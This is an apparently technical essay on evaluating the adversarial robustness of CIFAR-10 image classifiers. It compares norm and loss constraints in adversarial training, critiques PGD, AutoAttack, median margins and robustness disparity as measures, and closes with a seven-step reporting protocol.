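PGD searches for perturbations with high loss, but with more than two classes, the perturbation with the highest loss may not cause an error even when another one does. Suppose the norm ball around an image contains two candidate perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.30 and each of nine wrong classes about 0.08, so the loss is 1.20 and the answer is still correct. The second gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.50, so the loss is 0.80 but the answer is wrong. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy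 selects the first perturbation, and the image is wrongly counted as robust.

AutoAttack avoids this problem by also targeting nine wrong classes one at a time. This seems to explain most of the correction for max-margin training. The max-margin model kept 50.12% accuracy against Croce and Hein's version of PGD with cross-entropy, and 50.26% with a loss that does not depend on logit scale. Targeting particular classes with the second loss reduced accuracy to 41.74%. So logit scale was not the main problem for max-margin training, although it was for geometry-aware training.

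Running PGD for more steps does not necessarily help. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that PGD had converged by 100 steps, and Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 small steps barely reduced the model's accuracy. An attack that has stopped improving may be stuck, or it may have maximized an unhelpful loss.

This problem is especially likely with a method that uses a PGD attack to set each image's perturbation or weight. If the attack underestimates how vulnerable some images are, training neglects those images, and a test with a similar attack will underestimate their vulnerability too. Strength-adaptive training uses cross-entropy in its search, so a test that uses only cross-entropy is a poor check on it.

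AutoAttack can miss errors too. In instructions reposted on Ecosyste.ms, RobustBench invites researchers to submit results from attacks designed for a particular model, especially when AutoAttack displays a warning that it may have overestimated robustness.

### What a leaderboard rank measures

In 2026, the highest AutoAttack accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is still 73.71%, from the 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues. The loss-threshold models of Yu and colleagues are more than 20 points lower, but this gap is weak evidence about loss constraints.

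Network size and training data account for much of the spread on the leaderboard. Adversarial weight perturbation, for example, reaches an AutoAttack accuracy of 49.96% with Yu and colleagues' PreAct ResNet-18, 56.17% with a WideResNet-34-10, and 60.04% with a WideResNet-28-10 and extra data. The gap between the lowest and highest of these is 16 times the gain Yu and colleagues obtained from a loss threshold. A high leaderboard rank is therefore evidence of a strong overall recipe, and measuring what the constraint contributed requires a comparison with the same network and data.

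### Two curves that cross

A robustness curve shows how accuracy declines as the test radius grows. Robust accuracy at a radius of ε is the share of images whose margin is larger than ε, counting an image the model already gets wrong as having a margin of zero.

The two constraints can produce accuracy curves of different shapes, so one model may be better at small radii and the other at large ones. In a hypothetical example, model A loses accuracy quickly beyond 8/255, while model B starts lower and declines more steadily.

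| Test radius | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (natural accuracy) | 88% | 76% |
| 4/255 | 72% | 63% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 49% |
| 12/255 | 22% | 37% |
| 16/255 | 6% | 27% |

If accuracy changes in a straight line between these radii, the curves cross at about 8.7/255. The usual test at 8/255 favors A, while a test at 9/255 would favor B. Other summaries of the same curves disagree as well:

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
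|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, 0 to 8/255 | 70.7% | 62.7% | A |
| Average accuracy, 0 to 16/255 | 48.0% | 50.4% | B |
| Median margin, all images | 8.3/255 | 7.7/255 | A |
| Median margin, correctly classified images | 9.1/255 | 11.7/255 | B |
| Robustness disparity | 4.8 | 3.2 | B |

No summary is right for every use. Someone who expects few attacks, all of them small, should prefer A, and someone who expects attacks of 12/255 should prefer B. The full curve lets readers choose between them.

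An average over several radii doesn't show at which radii a model is accurate, and its value depends on the range chosen. Here, extending the range from 8/255 to 16/255 changes which model has the highest average. The average also gives large and small radii equal weight, although some large perturbations change what people see in an image.

Averaging accuracy over several attack radii does not correct for weak attacks. In Ding and colleagues' results, max-margin training with a d_max of 32/255 led standard training at 8/255 by 2.1 points, averaged over natural accuracy and accuracy at eight attack radii. That lead would disappear if their attacks overestimated accuracy by 2.4 points more for max-margin training than for standard training at each radius. This is quite possible, because at 8/255 AutoAttack lowered the max-margin model's reported accuracy by 2.7 points more than the 2018 standard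 model's.

A curve of robust accuracy against radius can reveal a failed attack. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 12/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius. If measured accuracy rises, the attack at the larger radius missed perturbations that the attack at the smaller radius found. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, found a similar failure when they limited the total change to an image and then also limited the change to each colour value. The second limit only removed options, yet it raised an attack's success rate on one ImageNet model from 63.50% to 67.25%. They report such results without smoothing them, which is good practice for robustness curves too.

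In their main experiment, across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, they could cap each colour value's change at 32/255 or less and keep a median of 97% of the attack's success. The median size of the largest change fell by 80%. Perturbations with the same L-1 limit can therefore be very different, and even a complete curve for one norm does not describe how a model handles each kind.

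### The smallest successful perturbation

A smallest-perturbation attack estimates each image's margin directly, so one run can produce a whole robustness curve. This suits models trained under a loss constraint, because the test does not require a radius in advance. AutoAttack includes one such attack, FAB, but the standard score uses only whether FAB succeeds within ε. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) is more recent and adjusts its radius as it runs. Shirian and colleagues used FMN as one of their three attacks.

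Researchers often summarize the margins by their median, which is the radius where the robustness curve passes 50%. The median doesn't describe the shape of the curve on either side of that radius. In the example, A has the larger median even though it classifies almost no images correctly at 16/255, where B still classifies 27% correctly. If a model's natural accuracy is below 50%, its median over all images is zero, no matter how robust its correct answers are.

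Leaving out images that the model already misclassifies raises Model B's median from 7.7/255 to 11.7/255, partly because the calculation ignores Model B's lower natural accuracy. Each model's median also covers a different set of images, so papers that report a median should specify which images it covers.

Relying on one such attack is risky as well. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model with 79.28% natural accuracy. FAB found no successful perturbation within 0.031 for any image the model classified correctly, but the full AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 18.50%. Margins from FAB alone would have made a weak model look robust. It is safer to use the smallest perturbation that any of several attacks finds for each image.

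### Accuracy lost per unit of radius

Yu and colleagues proposed a measure of their own, robustness disparity, which is the average accuracy lost per unit of radius:

RD = (1/n) Σᵢ (A₀ − Aᵢ) / εᵢ

Here A₀ is natural accuracy, Aᵢ is robust accuracy at radius εᵢ, and n is the number of radii. Model A loses 16, 36, 66 and 82 points of accuracy at the four radii. Dividing these losses by the radii (4, 8, 12 and 16, in units of 1/255) gives 4.0, 4.5, 5.5 and 5.1, which average 4.8 points per 1/255. Model B averages 3.2. Lower values mean a flatter curve.

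A classifier that gives every image the same answer has a perfect disparity of zero. A useful model can also lower its disparity by getting worse. Suppose model A starts misclassifying the 16% of images that it previously got wrong only when they were perturbed by 4/255. Its natural accuracy falls from 88% to 72%, and its robust accuracy at the four radii is unchanged. Its disparity drops from 4.8 to 2.7, so A now appears better than B.

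A real model can also have a lower disparity than another while having lower natural and robust accuracy. With AutoAttack accuracy measured only at 8/255, standard training in Yu and colleagues' results has a disparity of 4.22. Their model with a ρ of 1.5 and an ε_max of 20/255 has the lowest disparity, 3.24. But it has lower natural accuracy than standard training (71.89% against 82.02%) and lower robust accuracy (45.96% against 48.23%), so a user would have no reason to prefer it at radius 0 or 8/255.

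Disparity is therefore useful only when reported with the accuracies used to calculate it. It can describe the shapes of two curves that start at about the same natural accuracy. Papers also need to list the radii, since the same drop in accuracy counts twice as much toward disparity at 4/255 as at 8/255.

### Adversarial loss as a score

Adversarial loss is a poor way to compare models, though it is natural to report for a method with a loss threshold. It depends on the scale of the logits, which can change without changing the model's answers. It also combines the number of errors with the model's confidence in them.

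Suppose one model has an adversarial loss of 0.2 on 60% of images and 3 on the rest. Its average loss is 1.32 and its robust accuracy is 60%. A second model has a loss of 1 on every image, so its average loss is lower. But it gets every image wrong, because it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.37 and puts nearly all the rest on one wrong class.

Under a loss constraint, the adversarial loss on the training images mostly reflects the chosen threshold, so it does not show which of two models is more robust. A low adversarial loss on test images can also result from a weak attack rather than a robust model.

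The loss is more useful for comparing attacks on a single model. Croce and Hein compared attacks this way on four models, and their version of PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with a fixed step size. The better attack is still the one that causes more errors, since a higher loss does not always mean more errors.

### A reporting protocol

For CIFAR-10, the following procedure would allow a fair comparison between a norm constraint and a loss constraint:

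1. Set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation, and do not use the test images until every choice is final. Use the validation images to choose ε for the norm constraint, ρ and ε_max for the loss constraint, and the stopping epoch for both. Give each method a similar number of trial runs.

2. Decide in advance what counts as best. One reasonable rule is the highest robust accuracy at 8/255 among settings with at least 80% natural accuracy. For quick validation, use an attack that aims at particular wrong classes, then run AutoAttack on the few best settings. With 5,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a fine grid of thresholds is not worth the computation. If several settings are nearly tied, repeat them with different random seeds.

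3. Include fixed-radius baselines at 8/255, at ε_max and at the average radius that the loss constraint used in training. Keep the network, data, number of epochs and extra techniques the same, and report how many attack steps each method needed. If the loss-constrained model is better than all the fixed-radius models at similar natural accuracy, the improvement probably comes from varying the radius between images.

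4. Describe the perturbations used in training. Besides ρ and ε_max, report the median radius, the share of images left unchanged and the share that reached ε_max without reaching ρ, at several points during training. If most images reach ε_max, the method is in practice a norm constraint with that radius.

5. Test all final models on the same images at 0, 2/255, 4/255 and so on up to 16/255, using AutoAttack at each radius. Keep the raw results to check for failed attacks. Then carry every successful perturbation over to the larger radii, where it is still allowed. This correction can only make the estimate more accurate, and it removes any false rise in the curve. Above 8/255, have people check a sample of the successful perturbations for changed labels.

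6. Run a smallest-perturbation attack as well, and combine its results with AutoAttack's for each image. Report the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the margins over all test images, including those with a margin of zero. If the two kinds of attack disagree widely, design an attack for that model before drawing conclusions.

7. Publish the full curves, with natural accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 in a table for comparison with earlier work. Give results for both the checkpoint chosen on the validation images and the last one, from at least three training runs. For each pair of models, also count the test images that only one of them classifies correctly under attack. With 10,000 test images, if model A alone is right on 800 and model B alone on 740, the difference is 0.6 points with a standard error of about 0.4, too small to establish that A is better.
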